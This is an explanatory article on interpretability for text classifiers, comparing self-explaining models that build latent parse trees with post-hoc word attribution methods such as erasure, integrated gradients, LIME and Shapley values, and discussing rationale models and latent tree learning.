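# Latent parse trees as explanations in text classification, compared with feature attribution

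## What is the difference between a classifier that explains itself and one that is explained afterwards?

Text classification is the automatic sorting of texts into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter has two categories, a news archive has perhaps a dozen, and a sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and output a category without an explanation. Many researchers have tried to provide one, usually by marking the words that mattered most.

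A smaller part of that literature uses parse trees. A parse tree is a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones, until a single node covers the whole sentence. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model for Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (Hu, Kong and Tu, 2023) present classifiers that learn to build such trees from little more than sentences and their labels, and the trees also serve as the explanations.

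The invented review "not funny but moving" shows why someone might build a classifier that explains itself. "Funny" and "moving" are both praise, but "not" negates the first, and "but" signals that the second decides the verdict.

### How a classifier turns words into a verdict

A neural network computes with numbers, so its first step replaces each word with a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. An encoder combines the vectors of the whole text, and a last layer turns the result into one raw score per category. The softmax function then converts the raw scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

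$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of category $k$. If "not funny but moving" received a raw score of 2.0 for positive and 0.5 for negative, the probabilities would come to about 0.82 and 0.18.

Most of the classifier's computation happens in the encoder. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced an encoder that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, still describe as the most widely used of its type. BERT is a contextual encoder, which means the vector for a word depends on the words to its left and right, so "moving" gets one vector in a film review and another in an advertisement for removal vans. Devlin and colleagues trained it on books and Wikipedia by selecting 15 per cent of the word pieces, hiding most of those, and training the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text. To classify a text,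 BERT puts a special marker in front of it, mixes all the vectors through twelve or more layers, and uses the marker's final vector as a summary of the text. A new task needs only one extra layer of weights and some further training.

This mixing makes the verdict hard to explain. By the last layer, the vector above "funny" also carries information about "not", and nobody can tell from the weights how each word affected the verdict. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) suspect in *ERASER* that this mixing is why attention weights, which set how much of each vector goes into the mix, are unreliable as explanations.

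Encoders of this sort may still be useful even though large language models can classify a text on request. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that, on four standard datasets, fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family matched and often beat prompted language models, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. The language models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken, so the accuracy result may be out of date. The gap in cost has probably lasted better, since it comes partly from generating an answer token by token, which newer models also do.

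### When the explanation arises, and what it looks like

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, call an explanation self-explaining if the process that makes the prediction also produces the explanation, and post-hoc if the explanation requires another operation after the prediction. By that definition, 36 of the 50 papers they surveyed used self-explaining methods. The number is high largely because they counted attention weights, which any attention-based network produces whether or not anyone wants an explanation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most techniques for large language models as post-hoc.

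A stricter way to distinguish the two is by how the model was trained. A post-hoc method computes an explanation for a model already trained without it, while a self-explaining classifier is designed to produce the explanation as part of making its prediction.

Whether a classifier explains itself or is explained afterwards doesn't determine the form of the explanation, which may be words or a tree. Explanations made of words are called feature attribution. They either give each input word a salience score, a number for how much it influenced the prediction, or select a rationale, a subset of the words that is supposed to be sufficient grounds for the prediction. People often confuse timing with form, as if post-hoc explanations had to be words and self-explaining classifiers offered something richer. Hu and colleagues do this when they object that post-hoc methods offer attribution for words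 but not for phrases or clauses, which was no longer true when they wrote it.

A tree can also explain a classifier afterwards. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduces HEDGE, which explains a finished classifier by repeatedly splitting the text where the pieces interact least. This produces a tree with a score for every piece. In the negative review "a waste of good performance", LIME, a popular post-hoc method that scores single words, picks out "waste". HEDGE's tree also shows how the surrounding words outweigh "good".

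An explanation made of words can also be part of the prediction itself. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) jointly trained a generator, which selects a few words as the rationale, and an encoder, which predicts from those words alone. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

| | Words | Tree |
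|---|---|---|
| **During prediction** | Lei and colleagues: a generator selects a rationale and the encoder predicts from it alone | Hu and colleagues: the classifier builds a tree, labels its nodes and collects the answer from them |
| **Afterwards** | LIME: a simple model, fitted to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, supplies word scores | Chen and colleagues: HEDGE splits the text and scores every piece |

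The methods in the upper row also differ in whether the prediction must depend on the explanation. In Lei and colleagues' design it must, since the encoder sees only the words selected as the explanation. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a model that scores the words and classifies the text in a single pass, but classifies from the complete text. Brinner and Zarrieß count this as an advantage, because the scores then describe the decision without determining it. However, the scores could in principle fail to reflect how the model reached its decision. Likewise, a model could produce a parse tree together with its prediction without using the tree to make that prediction.

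### One review, two explanations

A constituent is a group of adjacent words that forms one node of a parse tree. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, describe the underlying idea as groups of words behaving like single units. In the running review "not funny" is such a unit, and so is "but moving"; "funny but" is not. A binary parse tree joins exactly two constituents at each step. Here are two explanations of the same positive verdict, with scores invented for the purpose:

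```
Word scores               Tree

not      -0.4                  positive
funny    +0.2                   /     \
but      +0.1             negative   positive
moving   +0.8               /  \      /  \
                          not funny but moving
```

The left-hand column is quick to read and shows how much each word contributed. "Moving" contributed most to the verdict, and "not" pulled the other way. But the column doesn't link "not" to "funny", so readers have to make that connection from their own knowledge of English. The tree makes the connection explicit, with a negative phrase on the left and a positive one on the right, though it has no numbers and doesn't show how close the decision was.

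Grouping the words differently can change a review's correct label. Four words in a fixed order can form five binary trees. In one of them, [not [funny [but moving]]], "not" applies to the other three words. On that reading, the review means that the film is neither funny nor moving, so the classifier should label it negative.

### Sentiment composition and three kinds of tree

The principle at work is sentiment composition. As Jiang and colleagues define it, the polarity of a constituent depends on the polarities of its parts and on the rule that joins them. It is a special case of an old idea about language, which Hu and colleagues quote from the linguist Barbara Partee, that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how syntax combines them. Trees differ in how much of this they show. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three forms, drawn here for the running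 review:

```
   Untagged tree             Sentiment tree            Semantic tree

         *                         P                         P
      /     \                   /     \                   /     \
   *          *              N          P              N          P+
  /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \            /  \      /  \
 *    *    *    *          O    P    O    P          D    P    +    P
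not funny but moving      not funny but moving      not funny but moving

P positive   N negative   O neutral   D negator
+ priority riser   P+ positive with raised priority
```

An untagged tree shows only how the words group. A reader can see that "not" goes with "funny" but has to guess the result of combining them.

A sentiment tree puts a polarity label or score on every node. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labeled this way, popularized the form, and post-hoc methods like HEDGE produce a version of it. Jiang and colleagues object that some words serve a function in the sentence but have no sentiment of their own. In the middle tree, "not" is neutral and "funny" is positive, yet together they are negative, and no label accounts for the reversal. In the right half, a neutral "but" joins a positive "moving", and the labels also don't show why the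 result outweighs the negative half.

The semantic tree adds labels for those jobs. "Not" becomes a negator, D, and "but" a priority riser, +, a word that lifts what follows it above what came before. Three rules then take the sentence from its words to its verdict:

- D P → N: a negator turns a positive constituent negative ("not funny").
- \+ P → P⁺: a priority riser gives a positive constituent priority ("but moving").
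- N P⁺ → P: when a negative constituent meets a positive one with priority, the positive one wins.

A set of rules like this is a context-free grammar. It has terminal symbols, which are the words; non-terminal symbols, which are the labels; rules that relate a label to the string of symbols it may consist of; and a start symbol for the top of the tree. Textbooks such as Jurafsky and Martin's put the whole to the left of the arrow and its parts to the right. Jiang and colleagues reverse the arrow because they follow the tree upwards, and they allow two symbols at the top, P and N, because those are the possible classifications. "Context-free" means that a rule applies regardless of what surrounds the constituent. For example, a negator and a positive phrase make a negative phrase anywhere in any sentence. A derivation is the sequence of rule applications that connects the top symbol with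 the words, and the semantic tree shows one derivation.

The label tree of Hu and colleagues belongs with these three but is not limited to sentiment. Each node has one of the task's labels or an empty label, so the same method can mark one part of a spoken command as a request for an address and another as a request for directions.

In the 2023 models the tree is also a latent variable, which means the model has to infer it because it is not in the training data. The training example for the running review would be four words and the label "positive", with no brackets and nothing marking "not" as a negator. The rationales of Lei and colleagues are latent in the same sense, since the training data do not show which words the generator should select.

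### Plausibility and faithfulness

A tree like the right-hand one calls for care because it is pleasant to look at. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning behind its prediction. Researchers had often measured the two as one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong about some inputs.

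An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the case of a separate text generator that has learned from explanations written by people. It might say of the running review, "the film fails as a comedy, but it touches the viewer," even if the classifier simply labels any text containing "moving" as positive. The comment would be sensible, but it would be a false account of how the classifier reached its decision. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, illustrate this with a heat-map that highlights irrelevant words in a positive film review. It looks absurd, but it may be an accurate picture of a poor classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome of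 all when a judge relies on a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for inherently interpretable models because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the models compute. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. Even a correct map of which parts of the input a network uses doesn't show how it uses them.

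Hu and colleagues cite this argument as a motive for their design, but it does not automatically apply to their model. One of Rudin's examples of an interpretable model is a list of three if-then rules about age and past offences. Hu and colleagues' classifier has more than 60 million parameters, and the label on each node of its tree comes from a neural network that is as opaque as any other. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking inherent interpretability on trust, and ask that explanations from self-explaining models be tested for faithfulness in the same way as post-hoc ones. Researchers had also considered attention inherently interpretable, until tests cast doubt on whether its weights were faithful.

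## What do word scores and rationales say about a prediction?

Salience scores from different methods measure different things, even though they usually all appear as a column of numbers or a sentence with some words shaded. Five common methods are erasure, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for one category, such as positive, given the text $x$.

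### Erasure and gradients

Erasure is the simplest method. Delete one word, run the classifier again and record the difference:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. The score answers the question of how much the output would change if this word vanished and every other word stayed.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. The negative scores were more useful because they identified words that misled the classifier. In their best network, the most misleading word was "revelatory", from a review labelled negative that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance". Li and colleagues attributed the error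 to the concession, which a classifier can only handle by relating the two halves of the sentence. They worked this out by reading the sentence, since the score of −0.90 only identified the misleading word.

Erasure also works poorly when words are redundant. In "funny and moving", either adjective is enough for a positive prediction, so deleting one changes little and both get low scores. Deleting a word can also leave unnatural text. Without "funny", the running review becomes "not but moving", and the output might change simply because the training data contained no such text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, raise the same concern about images with missing pixels.

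Gradient methods don't delete anything. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the input itself:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows that this score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which treats the network as linear. The score is therefore the amount by which the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero and the output kept changing at its present rate.

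The gradient can be a poor guide to how much an input contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, although nothing else could have raised the output. A classifier's output may be similarly flat when its prediction is very confident.

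Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole route from a blank input to the real one:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For text, the blank input $x'$ usually has a vector of zeros in place of every word. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the word vectors move together from their blank values to their actual values, and each score measures how much that word contributed to the change in output along the way. The scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the route usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of this difference.

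No one could write a text of zero vectors, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend its use by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. They also argued from a list of axioms that their method was the natural choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers new characterizations, each with its own axioms, so the case for the method depends on which axioms one accepts.

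### LIME and Shapley values

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It removes random words from the text many times over, runs the classifier on each altered copy $z$, and looks for the word weights $w$ that best reproduce the outputs:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

The list $z'$ has a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed, and $w_0$ is a constant. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, to keep the result readable. The weights define the short weighted sum of words that best imitates the classifier on texts close to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no good imitation if the classifier is highly non-linear even among these texts, though the error of the fit gives some indication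 of this.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the classifier's output:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $S$ is any selection of them that leaves out word $i$. The bracket is the change in the output when word $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. A word's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words of the text could be added.

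Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the popular form of this approach, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that add up a score per word, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must sum to the model's output, an absent word must get zero, and if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much in every context, the word's score must not fall. LIME's usual weighting violates the first condition, the third, or both.

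The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since a review of 20 words has over a million selections. Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which samples selections and fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but changes the factor $\pi_x$ so that the result approaches the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP also needs a rule for what the classifier receives in place of a missing word. Ideally, it averages the classifier's output over the words that could plausibly stand there, but practical shortcuts often assume that words occur independently of each other, which is false for words like "not" and "funny".

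### A Shapley value for "not funny"

Suppose a classifier gives 0 for an empty text, 0 for "not", +2 for "funny" and −2 for "not funny", with positive numbers for praise. There are only two orders to average over:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "funny" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 − 0 = 0 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| "funny" first | −2 − 2 = −4 | 2 − 0 = +2 |
| **Average** | **−2** | **0** |

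The scores add up to −2, which is the correct output. But "funny" gets a score of zero, as if it were irrelevant, even though it raises the output by 2 on its own and lowers it by 2 after "not".

A cruder classifier ignores "funny" and treats "not" as a negative word. It gives 0 for the empty text, −2 for "not", 0 for "funny" and −2 for both together. Its Shapley values are also −2 for "not" and 0 for "funny", so they don't distinguish it from the first classifier, even though only the first has anything like negation.

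The missing information is the interaction, the part of the output that neither word produces alone. For the first classifier it is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4, and for the second it is zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that a word's erasure score is its own effect plus the whole of every interaction it takes part in. Erasure would therefore give "not" 0 − 4 = −4 and "funny" 2 − 4 = −2. These scores sum to −6 because they count the interaction twice. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two words.

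The gradient methods need outputs for words that are only partly present. If $a$ and $b$ stand for the presence of "not" and "funny" on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest formula that fits the first classifier is $f = 2b - 4ab$. All five methods then give these scores:

| Method | not | funny | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients | −2 | 0 | −2 |
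| LIME, all copies weighted equally | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley values | −2 | 0 | −2 |

LIME's linear model also includes a constant of +1, so it predicts −1 for "not funny", where the classifier gives −2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree partly by luck. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input of 1, while the Shapley method gives each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

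The scores correctly measure what they are defined to measure, but none of them measures whether one word reversed another. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs. The rule D P → N in the semantic tree represents the reversal explicitly.

An explanation made of words can come closer to describing how words combine if it uses rules instead of scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Nothing Else Matters* that word weights don't show which other texts they apply to. They propose anchors, which are if-then rules under which the prediction stays the same, with high probability, however the rest of the input changes. An anchor for the first classifier might require both "not" and "funny", which would link the two words without describing how one affects the other.

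### Classifiers that predict from a rationale

Rationale models, which are self-explaining although they work on words, follow the design of Lei and colleagues. Their generator and encoder are now often called the selector and the predictor. Training repeats four steps:

1. The selector processes the full text and gives each word a probability of selection.
2. The model draws a 1 or a 0 for each word from those probabilities and drops the words with a 0.
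3. The predictor makes a prediction from the remaining words.
4. The training procedure adjusts both networks to lower a cost.

For a text with correct rating $y$ and prediction $\hat{y}$, the cost is

$$(\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the selector keeps word $t$. The first term rewards accuracy, the second penalizes long rationales and the third penalizes scattered ones. In the running review, "but moving" and "funny … moving" both have two words, but the second costs more because the selection switches on and off three times.

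The draws in step 2 complicate training because a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient. Lei and colleagues sample several rationales and make those with lower training loss more probable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that this sampling can make training erratic, since a text has an enormous number of possible rationales.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) avoids this problem. Its selector computes two numbers per word, which set the shape of a probability distribution between 0 and 1. The model draws a value from that distribution, stretches the range slightly beyond both ends, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many words therefore get exactly 0 or 1, yet the result still changes smoothly with the selector's numbers, so ordinary gradient training works.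 Occasionally a word gets a value in between, which weakens its input to the predictor without removing it. Users can also set in advance how much of the text the model should keep.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with five classes from very negative to very positive, this model reached 45.8 per cent accuracy using about 40 per cent of the text. A similar network using the full text reached 47.4 per cent, and a model with sampled 0s and 1s reached 42.2 per cent. Most of the dropped words had neutral sentiment, and Bastings and colleagues find it plausible that such words don't matter. However, neutral words may also include "not" and "but", which they don't count separately.

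The selected words also tend to look right to people. In beer reviews, 96 per cent of the words that Lei and colleagues' model chose for appearance came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 81 per cent for words with high attention weights, and Bastings and colleagues later reached 98 per cent. These results are evidence of plausibility, but they come from an easier version of the data, since Lei and colleagues had picked reviews in which the ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual.

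### How a selection can give away the label

Brinner and Zarrieß describe the original design as ensuring that the selected words are responsible for the prediction. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) disputes this with a contrived selector, which works out the verdict from the full text, then picks the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor only has to count the words it receives. For the running review, the selector would pick "not", and the predictor would answer "positive". The selected word did cause the predictor's output, but the selector, a neural network nobody can interpret, had already made the decision.

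A penalty on long rationales doesn't prevent this, because the code takes only one or two words. The rationale can also look sensible to the reader. According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), which summarizes a 2021 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, a selector can first predict a class and then pick words that strongly suggest it, so the predictor outputs the same class.

Something similar can happen without any elaborate code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) shows a hotel review from which the selector picked only a full stop, which the predictor had learned to treat as a sign of good service. This pattern can arise even if it isn't in the dataset. If the selector happens to choose full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor does better by relying on them, and training then pushes the selector to keep choosing them.

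One remedy is to add a third network that predicts the label from the leftover words, and to train the selector so that this network predicts poorly. Selecting only a full stop would then be a bad choice, because the third network could still predict the label from the rest of the review. The results are mixed. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) collects figures for another preparation of the beer reviews. There, adding the third network raised agreement with human annotators on aroma from 30 to 49 per cent. Agreement rose only from 14 to 16 per cent on appearance, and fell from 28 to 14 per cent on palate.

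Huang and colleagues propose instead that the predictor's internal features and output should be much the same for the rationale as for the full text. With this method, their model's agreement with people reached 80 per cent on appearance, 50 on aroma and 50 on palate. They present the method as an improvement in faithfulness, which these figures don't measure. Their selector also receives the correct label as an input, so a good match can't show which network made the decision.

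Other proposals have the model predict before it chooses a rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested classifying the full text first, then adding words to a rationale until it leads to the same prediction by itself. In *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020), the model solves the task from each sentence separately and learns to favour the sentences that did best. Since every sentence has to produce its own answer, there is probably less room for the choice of sentences to encode the answer, but the rationale can't be smaller than a sentence. On three datasets, the model's results were competitive with those of an ordinary BERT classifier.

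The problem was still open in 2025. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) applies the two-network design to pretrained language models, where a stronger selector can presumably also predict the label better by itself. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) moves away from the usual training objective of finding the rationale that carries the most information about the label. A coded rationale can score very well on that objective. Brinner and Zarrieß's model doesn't need a code, but only because its prediction doesn't have to depend on the rationale.

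### What word-based explanations do well

A great advantage of post-hoc attribution is that it works on existing classifiers. Erasure, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs, so they work even on a commercial model behind a paid interface. Gradient methods need access to the network. None of these methods needs a grammar or a parse tree, and none retrains or otherwise changes the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. Post-hoc methods can also produce rationales. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), for example, extracts them from a trained model.

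Rationale models require retraining, but the loss in accuracy is often small. Huang and colleagues found that predicting from rationales instead of full texts lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 91.7 to 90.3 on appearance and raised it slightly on palate.

Word scores are also useful for exposing bad classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time. They used LIME to show that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find that a network for sorting questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In both cases, the scores for single words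 are enough to reveal the problem, without a theory of how words combine.

The scores also have clear definitions, though what they measure may not be helpful. Anyone with the classifier can check the erasure score for "not" by deleting the word and running the classifier again. A Shapley value takes more runs, but it is just as well defined once one has decided how to represent a missing word.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

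Attribution can also score groups of words. If "not funny" counts as one unit, the invented classifier gives it a score of −2, and the misleading zero for "funny" disappears. The remaining problem is how to choose the units.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which units of text to score. It starts from words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then mark any phrase as a unit of its own. CafGa removes units at random from a prompt, collects ten answers from a language model for each altered version, and records how often the answer passes a test, such as containing "no". Kernel SHAP then uses these frequencies to compute a score for each unit.

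In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini is asked whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences picked out the two relevant ones, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user then scored some phrases separately, and those such as "signature and only dish" received high scores. Fidelity, a measure of how quickly the output changes as one removes or adds the top-scoring units, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

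Ten people used the tool to create explanations, and four machine-learning specialists compared the results with those of two automatic methods. The specialists preferred the human groupings 64 per cent of the time, MExGen's 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent. MExGen starts with large units and subdivides only the highest-scoring one. The study was very small, and the people without machine-learning experience found the tool hard to learn. Other tools take their units from a syntactic tree, or split the text repeatedly as HEDGE does.

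A self-explaining classifier can also choose phrases. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) describes a model that selects several short passages, makes a partial prediction from each, and adds these predictions using learned weights. Trained only on overall beer ratings, it found passages that matched aspects people had defined, such as aroma and palate. For the running review, such a model could in principle select "not funny" and "but moving" and show that the second outweighed the first. It would not show how "not" and "funny" came to be negative together. Antognini and Faltings also concede that nothing stops the model from picking up spurious correlations.

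With CafGa, the phrases that are scored come from the user's understanding of the text. High fidelity shows that removing those phrases changes the answer, but the model may have combined the words quite differently from the user.

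## How can a classifier learn a parse tree from sentence labels alone?

A classifier that builds its own parse tree doesn't need a user to mark the phrases, since it combines the words in the order that the tree sets. The difficulty is in training it. The training data don't include any trees, so the classifier has to find a useful one by itself, and there are a great many to consider. The number of binary trees over $n$ words is a Catalan number:

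$$C_{n-1} = \frac{(2n-2)!}{n!\,(n-1)!}$$

That gives 5 trees for 4 words, 4,862 for 10 and about 1.77 billion for 20.

Most methods divide the classifier into a parser, which gives each tree $t$ over the text $x$ a probability, and a composer, which follows a tree to turn the word vectors into one vector for the sentence. A last layer then predicts the label $y$ from that vector. The probability of a label is an average over all the trees:

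$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\; p(y \mid t, x)$$

Computing this directly for a 20-word review would mean running the composer 1.77 billion times. Using only the parser's highest-scoring tree avoids this, but ordinary training then fails, as Niculae, Martins and Cardie (2018) explain in *Towards Dynamic Computation Graphs via Sparse Latent Structure*. Suppose the best tree has a score of 1.2 and its nearest rival 0.9. Raising the best score to 1.21 changes neither the chosen tree nor the prediction, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the parser. The prediction would jump if the rival overtook the best tree, but a gradient only measures the effect of very small changes.

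### How two vectors become one

Most of these models use the same composer, the TreeLSTM. In the version of Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, every constituent has an output vector $h$ and a memory vector $c$. A parent $p$ gets its vectors from its left child $l$ and right child $r$:

$$\begin{aligned}
(i, f_l, f_r, o) &= \sigma\big(W[h_l; h_r] + b\big) \\
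g &= \tanh\big(W_g[h_l; h_r] + b_g\big) \\
c_p &= f_l \odot c_l + f_r \odot c_r + i \odot g \\
h_p &= o \odot \tanh(c_p)
\end{aligned}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps numbers to the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps them to the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates $f_l$ and $f_r$ set how much of each child's memory to keep, $i$ sets how much of the new content $g$ to add, and $o$ sets how much of the result the next step can use. The weights are the same at every node of every tree.

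In a simplified example, the memory has a single entry, which is 0 for "not" and +2 for "funny". If the two words together produce $f_r = 0.1$, $i = 0.9$ and $g = -1$, the memory for "not funny" is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.7. The gates depend on both children, so "not" can change what happens to "funny". A column of word scores leaves out this interaction. In practice the vectors have 100 to 600 unlabeled entries, and a reader can't see a reversal in them.

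The classifier of Hu and colleagues uses a small Transformer, the type of network that BERT consists of, instead of a TreeLSTM. It has four layers, takes the vectors of two neighbouring constituents and returns the vector of their parent:

$$e_{i,j} = f(e_{i,k},\, e_{k+1,j})$$

Here $e_{i,j}$ is the vector for words $i$ to $j$, and $k$ is the last word of the left-hand part.

### Learning to shift and reduce by reward

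Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the zero gradient by sampling trees and rewarding the good ones. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, call this model RL-SPINN. It reads the words from left to right and keeps unfinished constituents on a stack. A shift puts the next word on the stack, and a reduce replaces the top two items with their parent. Here is one way through the running review:

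```
Step   Action   Stack afterwards
1      shift    not
2      shift    not | funny
3      reduce   [not funny]
4      shift    [not funny] | but
5      shift    [not funny] | but | moving
6      reduce   [not funny] | [but moving]
7      reduce   [[not funny] [but moving]]
```

A sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ shifts and $n-1$ reduces, and each valid sequence of actions corresponds to exactly one tree. For "not funny but moving", four shifts followed by three reduces would give [not [funny [but moving]]]. At each step, a small network takes the top two items on the stack and the next word as input and outputs a probability for each action.

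The composer learns by ordinary gradients along the sampled tree. The parser learns by REINFORCE, a method that estimates the gradient from rewards:

$$\nabla_\phi \approx R \; \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(t \mid x)$$

The parser's weights are $\phi$, and the reward $R$ is the log-probability of the correct label. The probability of the sampled tree changes smoothly with $\phi$, even though the tree itself doesn't. Implementations usually subtract a typical reward from $R$, so that trees with a higher reward than that become more probable and the others less probable. Lei and colleagues trained their word selector on the same principle.

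On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, RL-SPINN reached 86.5 per cent accuracy. The same composer reached 85.3 per cent with conventional parse trees and 84.7 per cent reading from left to right. The training set had 98,794 examples, but the treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences, so Yogatama and colleagues apparently also trained on its labelled phrases. Their test on the Stanford Natural Language Inference data (SNLI) is cleaner because no phrase in it has a label. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. RL-SPINN reached 80.5 per cent on SNLI, compared with 80.2 per cent for reading from left to right.

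Training took three to four days on SNLI, partly because each sampled tree needs its own network structure, so the model processed one example at a time. The reward is also very uninformative, because a 20-word sentence takes 39 actions and the model receives only a single number for all of them at the end.

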